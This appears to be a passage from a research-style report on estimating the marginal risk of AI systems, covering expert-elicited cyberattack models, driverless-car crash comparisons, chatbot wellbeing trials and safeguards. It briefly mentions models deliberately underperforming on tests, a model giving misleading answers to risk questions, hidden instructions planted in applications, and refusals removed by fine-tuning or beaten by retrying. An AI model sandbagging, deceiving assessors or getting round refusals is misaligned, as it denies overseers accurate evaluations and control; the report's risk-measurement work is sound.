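In the invented example, experts might put the chance of success at 2.5% for a model that can solve every task up to a medium one, and at 3.5% for a model that can also solve a hard task. A new model halfway between the two would get 3%. Once the experts have provided the curve, a developer can use it for new models without consulting them again.

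### Asking the experts

SaferAI used the IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), a version of the Delphi method in which experts make separate estimates, compare their reasoning and then estimate again. Making the first estimates separately stops the most confident expert from determining everyone else's estimate.

For each question, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their percentage confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence. SaferAI also gave its experts background data and brought in superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, to question the experts' reasoning during the discussion.

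The procedure takes a lot of work. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The study covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, but each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, give a range and a reason for each of the 50 estimates, and then revise them. The team saved some effort by skipping any stage at which attackers already succeed at least 85% of the time, because AI can't improve much on that.

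For the other eight scenarios, the team simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds and having it answer as each of them. A human expert then checked the answers for plausibility.

### Simulating the uncertainty

Multiplying everyone's best guesses would hide how unsure the experts are, and it would usually give the wrong average as well. People tend to report the most likely value, which can be well below the mean. SaferAI fits a curve to each expert's answers. For quantities such as losses, the mean of the curve is

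*mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6*

Suppose the loss from a successful attack ranges from $40,000 to $260,000, with $90,000 most likely. The mean loss is $110,000, higher than the most likely loss because a few very expensive attacks raise the average.

A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's curves, multiplies the values and records the result. After many repetitions, the results show a range of possible harm, and an analyst can report the chance that expected annual harm exceeds a given dollar amount. Each draw takes all its values from the same expert so that a pessimist's success rates don't get mixed with an optimist's losses.

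The simulation calculates the chance of success separately. If an attacker has to complete every stage, it multiplies the stages' chances together. If the attacker can try two alternative methods, one with a 20% chance of working and the other with a 30% chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.8 × 0.7), or 44%. SaferAI tracks these relationships with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events depend on which others.

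The resulting range describes how unsure the experts are about average harm. It doesn't include chance variation from year to year, and it probably underestimates rare catastrophes. If one successful attack in 10,000 causes $1 billion of damage, such attacks add $100,000 to the average loss per success, enough to double the baseline figure in the invented example. An expert thinking about typical attacks could easily leave them out. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extreme losses separately.

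### Results for cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was in phishing by amateurs, where, according to the simulated experts, AI already helped with researching victims and writing personalized messages. The estimates describe the risk before safeguards, because they assume that criminals have full access to the model's abilities.

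The estimated risk fell in the remaining two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states. The simulated experts thought that the AI of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But the fall shouldn't reassure anyone, because part of it came from how the experts expressed uncertainty. They often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean even if the most likely value stays the same. In the example of the $110,000 mean loss, a symmetric range around $90,000 would cut the mean by 18%, even though nobody had suggested that AI makes attacks less damaging.

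SaferAI also estimated the risk from a hypothetical future model that could solve every task in both benchmarks, and the totals were significantly higher again. No single factor was the main cause of the increase in every scenario. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor, since the simulated experts expected the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure to hold criminals back.

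The paired scenarios for small and large targets gave no clear sign that AI lets ransomware gangs move on to larger victims. The estimated number of successful attacks rose a lot for small businesses but only modestly for large companies. The results were mixed for infrastructure sabotage, where more attackers chose large targets but successful attacks still grew faster against small ones.

In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of actors were as much as 70% lower. These factors are multiplied together, so if two are each 70% lower, the product is about 11 times smaller.

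We don't know which group was closer to the truth. If the humans were, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low, because all of them came from simulated experts. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated less risk from a model that could solve a harder task, even though such a model could by definition solve all the easier ones too. The humans mostly avoided this logical error.

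The study's capability levels are out of date. Its late-2025 level assumed a model that solved 55% of Cybench and an AI agent that solved 12.5% of BountyBench. By July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) had rejected Cybench as an indicator because the best models solved about 93% of it. On AISI's 32-step practice network, Claude Opus 4.5 completed an average of 11 steps in November 2025 and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and finished 6 times out of 10 in a later round of tests.

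Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They think the results are more useful for relative judgments, such as which problems to deal with first. Even relative judgments need care, because the narrow ranges that lowered the estimates for espionage affected some scenarios more than others and could have changed their order.

### Costs, bands and simpler formulas

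Google DeepMind has a different method, which measures the resources an attacker needs. According to Murray and colleagues, the researchers drew on more than 12,000 real incidents to choose representative attacks. They asked experts to identify the bottlenecks, defined as steps that take at least 10% of the attacker's total resources, and then measured how much AI reduces the resources those steps require.

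Suppose an attack takes $50,000 of time and equipment, split across four steps that cost $30,000, $13,000, $4,000 and $3,000. An AI system that did the cheapest step for free would save the attacker 6%, while one that halved the cost of the most expensive step would save 30%. A benchmark that tested only the cheapest step could make a model look alarming even if it barely helped the attacker.

This method is good at finding where AI matters to an attacker, and it needs fewer guesses about criminals. But it doesn't estimate expected harm. To convert a 30% saving into dollars of damage, an analyst still has to estimate how many more attacks criminals would carry out at the lower cost. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because costs combine money, time and knowledge, which are hard to express in one unit. They consider the two methods complementary, and cost data would improve their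 weakest estimates, the numbers of actors and attempts.

Even a rough probability may be too precise for a disaster that has never happened. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) builds on methods engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft, where they can often calculate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of individual parts. An AI model has no comparable set of parts, and it may fail in ways nobody has seen before. Assessors using the paper's method therefore place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each covering roughly a factor of ten, and write down the assumptions behind each choice.

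To choose a likelihood band, an assessor multiplies the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that harm follows. If these are 90%, 1% and 10%, the result is 0.09%, which falls in a band from 0.01% to 0.1%. If the true figure is a third of that, the band stays the same.

Bands suit a developer who needs to know whether the risk of an engineered pandemic is one in a million or one in a thousand, but they measure marginal risk poorly. In the invented extortion example, the baseline of $2.0 million and the new total of $5.15 million both fall between $1 million and $10 million, so the AI system would seem to add no harm. A rise from $9 million to $11 million would move the risk up a band, even though it adds less harm.

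A shorter formula may be enough for ordinary products, where there is no attack to divide into stages. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies a model's failure rate on a benchmark by how common the situation is in real use and by how severe the harm is. Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice in 2% of test conversations about a certain medicine, users have 500,000 such conversations a year, and each piece of bad advice causes an average of $50 of harm. The expected annual harm is $500,000. This estimate is meant to get the order of magnitude right, and its accuracy depends on how closely the test conversations match real ones. It is an absolute figure, so to find the marginal risk, the analyst still has to subtract the harm people would have suffered from whatever advice they got without the chatbot.

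### Missing data on failed attacks

To calculate a success rate, an analyst needs to know how many attacks failed, but hardly anybody publishes that. Murray and colleagues note that attackers mostly talk about their successes, while victims often stay silent to protect their reputations and can't report attacks they never noticed.

Undercounting failed attempts can distort the estimate of harm with AI even when the baseline is right. In the invented example, 20 successes a year cause $2.0 million of harm. If criminals make 2,000 attempts rather than 1,000, the success rate is 1% rather than 2%, but there are still 20 successes and the baseline harm is the same. Suppose an expert then estimates that AI will raise the success rate to 3%. That gives 30 successes from 1,000 attempts but 60 from 2,000. If the expert had instead estimated that AI would make success 1.5 times as likely, the answer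 would be 30 in both cases. When data on failures are poor, analysts should therefore ask experts for multipliers as well as success rates.

Even the total losses from cybercrime are uncertain. Anterola and colleagues started from an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. People reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. Anterola and colleagues scaled all their dollar figures to the $500 billion, so their estimate of the harm added by AI could be five times too high or half the true figure for this reason alone.

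### Factors that rise together

SaferAI's experts estimate the chance that an attacker passes each stage of an attack given that they have passed the one before. The method therefore doesn't quite treat the stages as independent, which is an objection critics sometimes raise to methods like this. Tying the stages to benchmark scores also accounts for some of what they have in common, since a better model helps with many of them at once.

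The more serious gap is that SaferAI doesn't model the link between two of the four factors, the chance of success and the number of actors, although an easier crime should attract more criminals. Suppose that, with AI, the number of actors could be 100, 260 or 420, and the chance of success 1%, 3% or 5%, with each value equally likely. If the two are independent, the expected harm is still $5.15 million. If they rise and fall together, the expected harm is about $6.56 million and the marginal risk is 45% higher, even though each factor's average is the same.

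Adding all the missing links would create new problems. Five parameters have ten possible pairwise correlations, while ten parameters have 45, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper that came out of a workshop of 22 experts and has several SaferAI staff among its authors. Experts would have to estimate these correlations too, with even less evidence. A better compromise may be to model only the one or two links that could change a decision.

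Some errors affect every factor. If a developer's tests understate what a model can do, perhaps because the testers gave up too soon or the model deliberately underperformed, all the estimates based on its score will be too low. Adding more scenarios doesn't correct the error, because they all use the same score.

### Benchmarks that run out

SaferAI's curves end at the hardest task on each benchmark, so every model that can solve that task gets the same risk estimate. The best models were close to the end of the Cybench curve less than a year after SaferAI used the benchmark.

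Analysts can move to a harder test. Anterola and colleagues chose AISI's 32-step network as their main indicator because finishing it requires a model to carry out a whole attack rather than solve separate puzzles. But models have beaten AISI's hardest network so quickly that any replacement may last only months, and experts have to provide new curves for each new test.

The choice of benchmark also affects the estimates, even before models can solve all of its tasks. In SaferAI's study, the human experts' estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench tasks than with Cybench tasks. This may be because BountyBench is closer to real attacks, or because the five tasks chosen from it covered a wider range of difficulty. The team couldn't tell which.

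### Defenders who adapt

SaferAI assumed that defences stay the same while attackers improve, reasoning that attackers will probably adopt AI faster. That may be reasonable for a forecast of a few months, but over a longer period, companies that lose money to attacks will spend more on security and use AI more themselves.

Anterola and colleagues estimated that models at the level of Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime if anyone could use them, before counting any benefit to defenders. About 73% of that would come from common crimes such as phishing and simple malware, where the researchers think defensive AI is most advanced.

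| Share of the added harm from common crimes that AI defences prevent | Total harm added by AI |
|---|---|
| 0% | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |

An assumption about defenders can therefore cut the estimate by more than half. But even if defenders prevented all the added harm from common crimes, more skilled attackers would still add about $18 billion. The conclusion that public access to such a model adds more than $1 billion in harm a year is much more reliable than any of the totals. It still depends on assumptions about how much AI helps attackers, since Anterola and colleagues chose the inputs and ran no simulation.

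An estimate that ignores adaptation can be too high, because better defences would lower the harm, or too low, because an easier crime would attract newcomers. An analyst can't assume that the two errors cancel. Jackson and colleagues suggest either building these reactions into the model, which requires many more estimates, or keeping the model simple and revising it often. The experts at their workshop doubted that the field has enough people and money to keep up.

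### Experts without feedback

Experience in cybersecurity may not make someone good at estimating how much a model would help criminals, because experts don't find out whether their estimates were right. Weather forecasters learn from their mistakes because they find out the next day whether it rained, but no cybersecurity expert has ever found out whether a model that could solve a certain puzzle raised criminals' success rate to 3%.

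The answers from SaferAI's nine experts suggest that some found the estimates hard to make. One gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as they should if they recognise they might be wrong. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some adjusted their ranges sensibly while others hardly did.

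Simulated experts are cheaper than human experts, but they get no better feedback, and using them is somewhat circular. Jackson and colleagues warn that analysts would be using AI models to judge the danger of similar models. A future model that recognised the purpose of the questions might give misleading answers. Regulators may also trust a number from a simulated panel less than an equally accurate one from people.

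SaferAI hopes to provide some feedback by publishing predictions of uplift trial results before the results are in. This would test the estimated success rates fairly well, but it would provide little evidence about how many criminals there are or how often they attack, the factors on which the human and simulated experts disagreed most.

### Why put numbers on it at all?

One alternative that avoids these problems is to skip the equation and ask experts to estimate the total harm directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) took this approach with 272 experts, who estimated how likely different levels of harm were over five years in ten areas, from physical injury to damage to democratic norms. An expert making an overall estimate can allow for adapting defenders, new kinds of attack and anything else that a fixed equation leaves out.

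A direct estimate may well be more accurate, but it is hard to check and doesn't show where a safeguard would help. Murray and colleagues reply to their critics that publishing specific numbers allows experts to "pinpoint exactly where they disagree". Suppose one analyst puts the marginal risk in the extortion example at $3.15 million and another puts it at $1.0 million. If they give only totals, they can't tell why they differ. If they also give the four factors, they may find that they agree about the success rate, but that the second analyst doesn't expect AI to change the number of criminals, how often they attack or how much each attack costs. In that case, data on how many attacks businesses face might settle the argument, but another trial of how well people hack with AI wouldn't.

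This reply works only for disagreements about the values of factors in the equation. SaferAI's equation has no factor for how defenders respond, so a critic who thinks that matters most has to build a different model. Jackson and colleagues think the field should have several models. If models with different assumptions rank the safeguards in the same order, a developer can rely on the ranking even when the totals are far apart. The two analysts agree in this way. A safeguard that returned the success rate to 2% would prevent $1.72 million of harm by the first analyst's figures and $1.0 million by the second's, and both would choose it over a safeguard against any other single factor.

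## Comparing an AI system with the process it replaces

The four-factor equation requires an attacker, which most AI products don't have. Harm can instead come from errors, as when a chatbot gives a patient bad advice or a robotaxi hits a cyclist, or from dependence, as when someone stops seeing friends because a chatbot is easier company. The baseline is whatever people would have used instead, which may be a human professional, an older tool or nothing. The marginal risk can easily be negative, because the people and tools that AI replaces also make mistakes.

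### When nobody knows the right answer

Evaluators often can't compare an AI system with a person by counting their mistakes, because nobody can tell which answers were wrong. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the Australian research agency CSIRO, gives four reasons. The right answer may be unknowable, since a court can't find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. It may arrive years late, as when a supplier turns out to be a fraud. It may cost too much to establish, or an organisation may prefer not to collect it because its staff don't want to be measured.

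MARIA (short for "marginal risk assessment without ground truth") compares things that an evaluator can observe in both the old process and the new one. It offers three kinds of comparison, and evaluators can use any or all of them:

- **Predictability** is how stable the answers are. The evaluator gives a system the same input many times, or rewords the input without changing its meaning, and measures how much the answers vary. Less variation counts as less risk.
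- **Capability** is how well and how quickly the system does the job, measured by benchmark scores, agreement with human reviewers, speed and cost. Chen and colleagues assume that a more capable system can also do more harm if nobody controls it, so a higher score doesn't automatically mean lower risk.
- **Interaction dominance** is how the systems fare against each other in automatically scored games. In a persuasion duel, each tries to change the other's beliefs and loses points for changing its own without good reason.

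One system ranks above another only if it is no worse on any chosen dimension and better on at least one. If neither ranks above the other, the evaluator calls them incomparable. This rule prevents a gain in speed from hiding a loss of fairness, but an evaluator who uses many dimensions will probably find most systems incomparable.

Chen and colleagues tried the framework on an organisation that scores written applications. Two people rate each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and a third steps in if their weighted totals differ by more than a set amount, such as one point. The organisation wanted to know whether it could replace one of the two raters with a language model. The researchers had the model score each application ten times and also gave it reworded and reordered versions.

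Both humans and AI gave stable scores, although rewording affected the AI slightly more. The AI agreed with humans less often than humans agreed with each other. It also changed how often a third reviewer was needed, and its scores may have slightly favoured large vendors. It saved time but made new attacks possible, such as hiding instructions in an application. Chen and colleagues published no figures for any of this, ran none of the games and carried out only two of the framework's four phases. The test case shows how to set up such a comparison, but doesn't establish whether the AI reviewer was safer.

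Checking whether reviewers agree can't reveal errors they share. In an invented example, reviewers either accept or reject bids. Each human is wrong on 20% of bids, and two humans make their mistakes independently. The AI is wrong on only 10%, but its human partner also gets all of those wrong, perhaps because both overrate fluently written bids.

| | Two humans | One human and the AI |
|---|---|---|
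| Reviewers agree | 68% | 90% |
| Third reviewer needed | 32% | 10% |
| Both wrong, so nobody notices | 4% | 10% |

Unnoticed errors have risen from 4% to 10%, even though the AI is more accurate than the person it replaced. The new pair also agrees more often, and the organisation needs fewer third reviews.

Chen and colleagues warn that agreement may be meaningless if one system learned from the other's data. But they also advise evaluators to save scarce expert checks for high-risk cases where humans and AI disagree, and those checks would miss every error the two share. Evaluators should use some of these checks on a random sample of cases where the reviewers agree. In the example, checking 50 such bids would uncover five or six errors.

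MARIA's starting assumptions also favor the AI system. The evaluator accepts the human process as tolerably safe, whereas the French transport rule requires a reference system with a clean record. In the test case, the evaluators also assumed that the AI brought no new kind of risk large enough to overwhelm existing safeguards, although they should check this as part of the assessment.

### Driverless cars against human drivers

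Crashes leave police reports and damaged cars, so analysts can count them directly. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Crashes avoided |
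|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 357 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 55 |

The human crash rates depend on several adjustments. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. It also assumes people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that last adjustment, the human rate for injury crashes would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%.

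The human and AI crash rates also need to use the same unit. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and a robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles. According to Waymo, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the lower figure as the human benchmark would make every driverless fleet look much worse relative to human drivers.

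*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is an independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body. It compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion human-driven miles in the same places. Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police, and in 81% fewer injury crashes.

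The researchers spent most of their effort deciding what counted as a crash. Driverless-car companies had to report even trivial bumps, while human drivers often report nothing. The researchers removed duplicates and cases where the automation was off, the car wasn't on a public road or no real crash had happened. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes. If they had counted all 736, and Waymo's driverless crashes included the same share of minor ones, Waymo would have appeared to crash about 50% more often than humans.

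That judgment is open to dispute, but the main result also holds under a different one. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used an AI model to apply a similar standard and counted 27% of the crashes as definitely or possibly reportable. If Waymo's count rose in proportion, its advantage would still be about 60%.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates a rate of 1.67 driverless incidents per million miles, against about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. These rates are not directly comparable. The driverless incidents include near misses and software faults, and they come from several jurisdictions, while the mileage data comes only from California. The paper itself urges caution about the comparison.

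Critics can also ask for a harder baseline than the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive people because nobody knows how many miles they drive. But it can compare its cars with newer human-driven ones. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so improvements in human-driven cars explain little of the gap.

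Waymo hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference from human drivers in fatal crashes alone, so it groups them with serious-injury crashes. Its figures also provide little evidence about safety in snow or on freeways.

Driverless crashes injure people less often than human ones partly because many driverless cars are empty. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody in it. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes that Jang compared and in 66% of the human ones, and empty cars account for about 42% of that gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag deploys have fallen as much as injury crashes. This is a good argument that the cars crash less. But an empty car carries no passengers, so crashes per mile may be the wrong measure of what the service adds.

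### More use can cancel a lower rate

Total harm is the number of uses multiplied by the harm per use. A system that halves the harm per use but triples the number of uses raises total harm by 50%, because 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

At an injury crash rate 82% lower than that of human drivers, Waymo's cars could drive 1 ÷ 0.18, or about 5.6 miles, for each human-driven mile they replace before injury crashes increased. How much total mileage could rise before that point depends on how much human driving Waymo replaces. The limit would be about 4.6% if Waymo replaced 1% of a city's human driving, and more than 450% if it replaced all of it. Waymo argues that its service could cause a net increase in crashes only if it raised total mileage by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic, but that threshold doesn't follow from the 82% lower crash rate.

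The answer therefore depends on how far the cars drive for each passenger journey and how passengers would have travelled otherwise. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) found that Waymo's cars in California drove 86 million miles between August 2023 and December 2025 and carried a passenger for 54% of them. The cars drove about 1.87 million miles for every million miles with a passenger on board. At Waymo's current injury crash rate, that much driving would lead to about 1.25 injury crashes.

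For the alternatives, Streetsblog California's *Half of Uber, Lyft Trips Replace More Sustainable Options* (2024) reports a survey of ride-hail users from 2018 and 2019. It found that 47% of trips replaced public transport, carpooling, walking or cycling, and almost 6% would not have happened at all. If the remaining 47% replaced ordinary car journeys, and Waymo's passengers are similar, the rough results are:

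| What passengers would otherwise have done | Injury crashes per million passenger miles without Waymo | With Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a human-driven ride-hail car that is empty for 40% of its miles | 6.28 | 1.25 | −80% |
| Driven themselves | 3.77 | 1.25 | −67% |
| The mix in the survey | 1.77 | 1.25 | −29% |
| Stayed at home | 0 | 1.25 | All of it added |

The row for the mix is deliberately unfavorable to Waymo. It is based on the assumptions that buses, bicycles and shared cars never crash and that shares of trips equal shares of miles. Waymo still does better, but by much less than 82%.

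There is some evidence that robotaxis generate extra trips. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) compared receipts from 268 Uber customers who started using Waymo with those of customers who never used it. Total ride-hail trips rose 11% among the adopters and fell about 12% among the others, while Uber trips fell by almost the same percentage in both groups. The adopters were unusually heavy riders who chose to try Waymo, so the figures don't prove that Waymo caused the increase.

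### Patients who would have had no advice

Suppose a clinic's telephone line advises 1,000 patients a year, and 2% of them, or 20 people, come to harm. The clinic replaces the line with a chatbot. The share who come to harm falls to 1%, but 3,000 patients a year use the chatbot, so 30 people come to harm. The extra use isn't always bad, because some of the new users got no advice before.

Whether the chatbot made things worse depends on how many of the 2,000 patients who previously got no advice were coming to harm. If 3% were being harmed unnoticed, the old total was 80 people and the chatbot prevents harm to 50. If most had trivial worries and only 0.2% were being harmed, the old total was 24 and the chatbot adds 6. The break-even rate is 0.5%. In either case, a clinic that looked only at its own records would see harm rise from 20 people to 30.

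This calculation already includes the harm the chatbot prevents. Benefits such as saved time or convenience need to be listed separately, because subtracting them from injuries means deciding how many saved hours are worth one injured patient.

Trials of health chatbots often compare the chatbot with no service. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, an app for college students, at three US institutions. Its chatbot, Sunnie, checks in with users and suggests short exercises meant to improve well-being. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), reports that a wellness chatbot improved students' emotional and general well-being over six weeks, compared with students who didn't get it.

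This is the right comparison for students who would otherwise have done nothing. It doesn't show whether a university should buy the app or hire another counsellor, or whether a fixed online course would have worked as well. A student with a serious illness who used the app instead of seeing a doctor could still end up worse off.

### A chatbot, a stranger or a journal

A chatbot for loneliness can look useless or harmful depending on the baseline. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which its researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting a fellow student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal.

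Loneliness fell by around 9% among students who texted a stranger and by around 2% among those who talked to a chatbot called Sam or wrote in a journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Loneliness therefore fell about as much with Sam as with a journal, and about 7 percentage points less than with a stranger. UBC adds that students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, so a study that measured only mood would have favoured Sam over the journal.

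Li (2025) notes in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* that the researchers registered the study in advance. But the design may have favoured the human pairs. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* points out that the pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The review also cites experiments in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger.

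Few students text a stranger every day outside a study, so the trial doesn't show what chatbot users would do without a chatbot. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) tested this more directly. It randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely, spent more time with people in person and asked others for help they might have got from AI.

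For these users, the alternative to AI was partly other people. But participants knew which group they were in, and a two-week break from a habit may feel different from never having had it. The loneliness results also don't measure anything participants lost by working without AI.

Dependence may take more than two weeks to appear. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports trials with 3,534 people in which researchers adjusted how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less but showed more signs of attachment to them. Using AI brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health, so a company could not take continued use as proof of benefit.

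### Averages that hide rising risk

Suppose 2% of patients came to harm under an old advice service. A chatbot lowers this to 1% for the 90% of patients who write fluently in its main language but raises it to 5% for the other 10%. The average falls to 1.4%, so the chatbot looks like an improvement even though the risk to the smaller group has more than doubled.

Companion chatbots probably have uneven effects of this kind. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarises research in which companions relieved loneliness for some isolated people, while heavy, emotionally dependent use made it worse, particularly for people with little human support. Isolated people could therefore have the most to gain and the most to lose. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the UBC trial, notes that university students have plenty of chances to meet people and that a chatbot might do more for isolated elderly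 adults, which a trial on students can't establish.

Driverless cars also reduce some kinds of crash less than others, although the published results don't show increases in any kind. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had, and 93% fewer involving pedestrians, but only 48% fewer rear-end crashes with injuries. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of its injury crashes. Across all operators, Jang found about 12 serious rear-end crashes in which a driverless car hit another vehicle for every 100 in which another vehicle hit a driverless car. If sudden braking by driverless cars caused some of these crashes, the people behind them would suffer part of the harm, but Jang found no sign of this in the data.

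The results also differ by city. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, the largest reduction among its three biggest markets. The two studies count different crashes, and Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the busier districts where its cars drive, which may explain the difference.

Subgroups with little data can also produce false alarms. IIHS found 4% more crashes in Austin, but the study included only 64 driverless crashes across all four cities, and few of the miles were in Austin. Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 21 million miles there. As in a pre-registered trial, analysts should choose subgroups before they see the results and give a range for each estimate.

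Sometimes the old process can continue for the people it serves better. If the clinic in the example kept its telephone line for the 10% of patients whose risk the chatbot raised, their risk would stay at 2%, and the average across all patients would fall to 1.1% instead of 1.4%.

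## Estimating how much risk a safeguard removes

If a clinic keeps its telephone line open for patients its chatbot serves badly, the effect of this safeguard is fairly easy to measure because the patients aren't trying to get around it. It is much harder to estimate how much harm a safeguard against misuse prevents, because people who want to misuse an AI system will look for a way past its safeguards or for another system without them.

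The residual risk is the marginal risk left after safeguards:

*residual risk = expected harm with the AI system and its safeguards − expected harm under the baseline*

The risk that safeguards remove is the system's marginal risk without them minus its residual risk with them. A developer has to test the system both ways to measure this, as *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends. Testing only the protected version can be badly misleading. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer them. After further training that removed its refusals and made it better at biology, it outscored human experts.

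### Where each safeguard acts

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, covers five current practices. One is testing before release, which blocks nobody but helps the developer decide whether and how to release a model. The other four act at different points on the path to harm:

| Safeguard | What it changes | If anyone can download the model |
|---|---|---|
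| Training-data filtering | What the model knows | Still works, though users can supply the missing information |
| Refusal training and similar methods | What the model is willing to answer | Users can often remove it easily |
| Monitoring | Which requests and answers get through, and who gets banned | The developer loses it |
| Access limits | Who can use the model at all | The developer loses them |

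The evidence on data filtering is mixed. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biological material and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that halving. With refusals trained out of both, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini on biology. Halving the data therefore had little effect, but we can infer little from this about more thorough filtering, because the remaining half may contain most of the same information.

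*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports better results. Its filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge, and the protection resisted tampering. But the models could still use that knowledge when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering should therefore remove the most risk where the information is hard to find.

A developer can also undo filtering for users it trusts by teaching the removed material back to the model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that this would be reasonably efficient for the developer but still quite expensive for an attacker. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on filtering as expensive, slow and prone to error, so precise estimates of what filtering achieves will probably remain scarce.

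Wallace and colleagues also tested refusal training. Some extra training cut gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without making the model less capable.

Monitoring is improving. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes a system that combines classifiers with probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal activity. It made fewer errors and cost much less to run, so a developer can afford to check more conversations.

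There is less evidence on access limits, and little evidence on how any of these safeguards perform outside tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring. An analyst usually has to work from test results.

### Why a catch rate is not the share of harm prevented

A filter that catches 95% of dangerous requests in testing may prevent less than 95% of the harm, because a blocked attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer bans accounts after five blocked requests, the chance falls to 23% until the attacker opens a new account.

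Retrying can be a very easy way to get past a model's refusals. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but that a few repeat attempts were enough to overcome the refusals.

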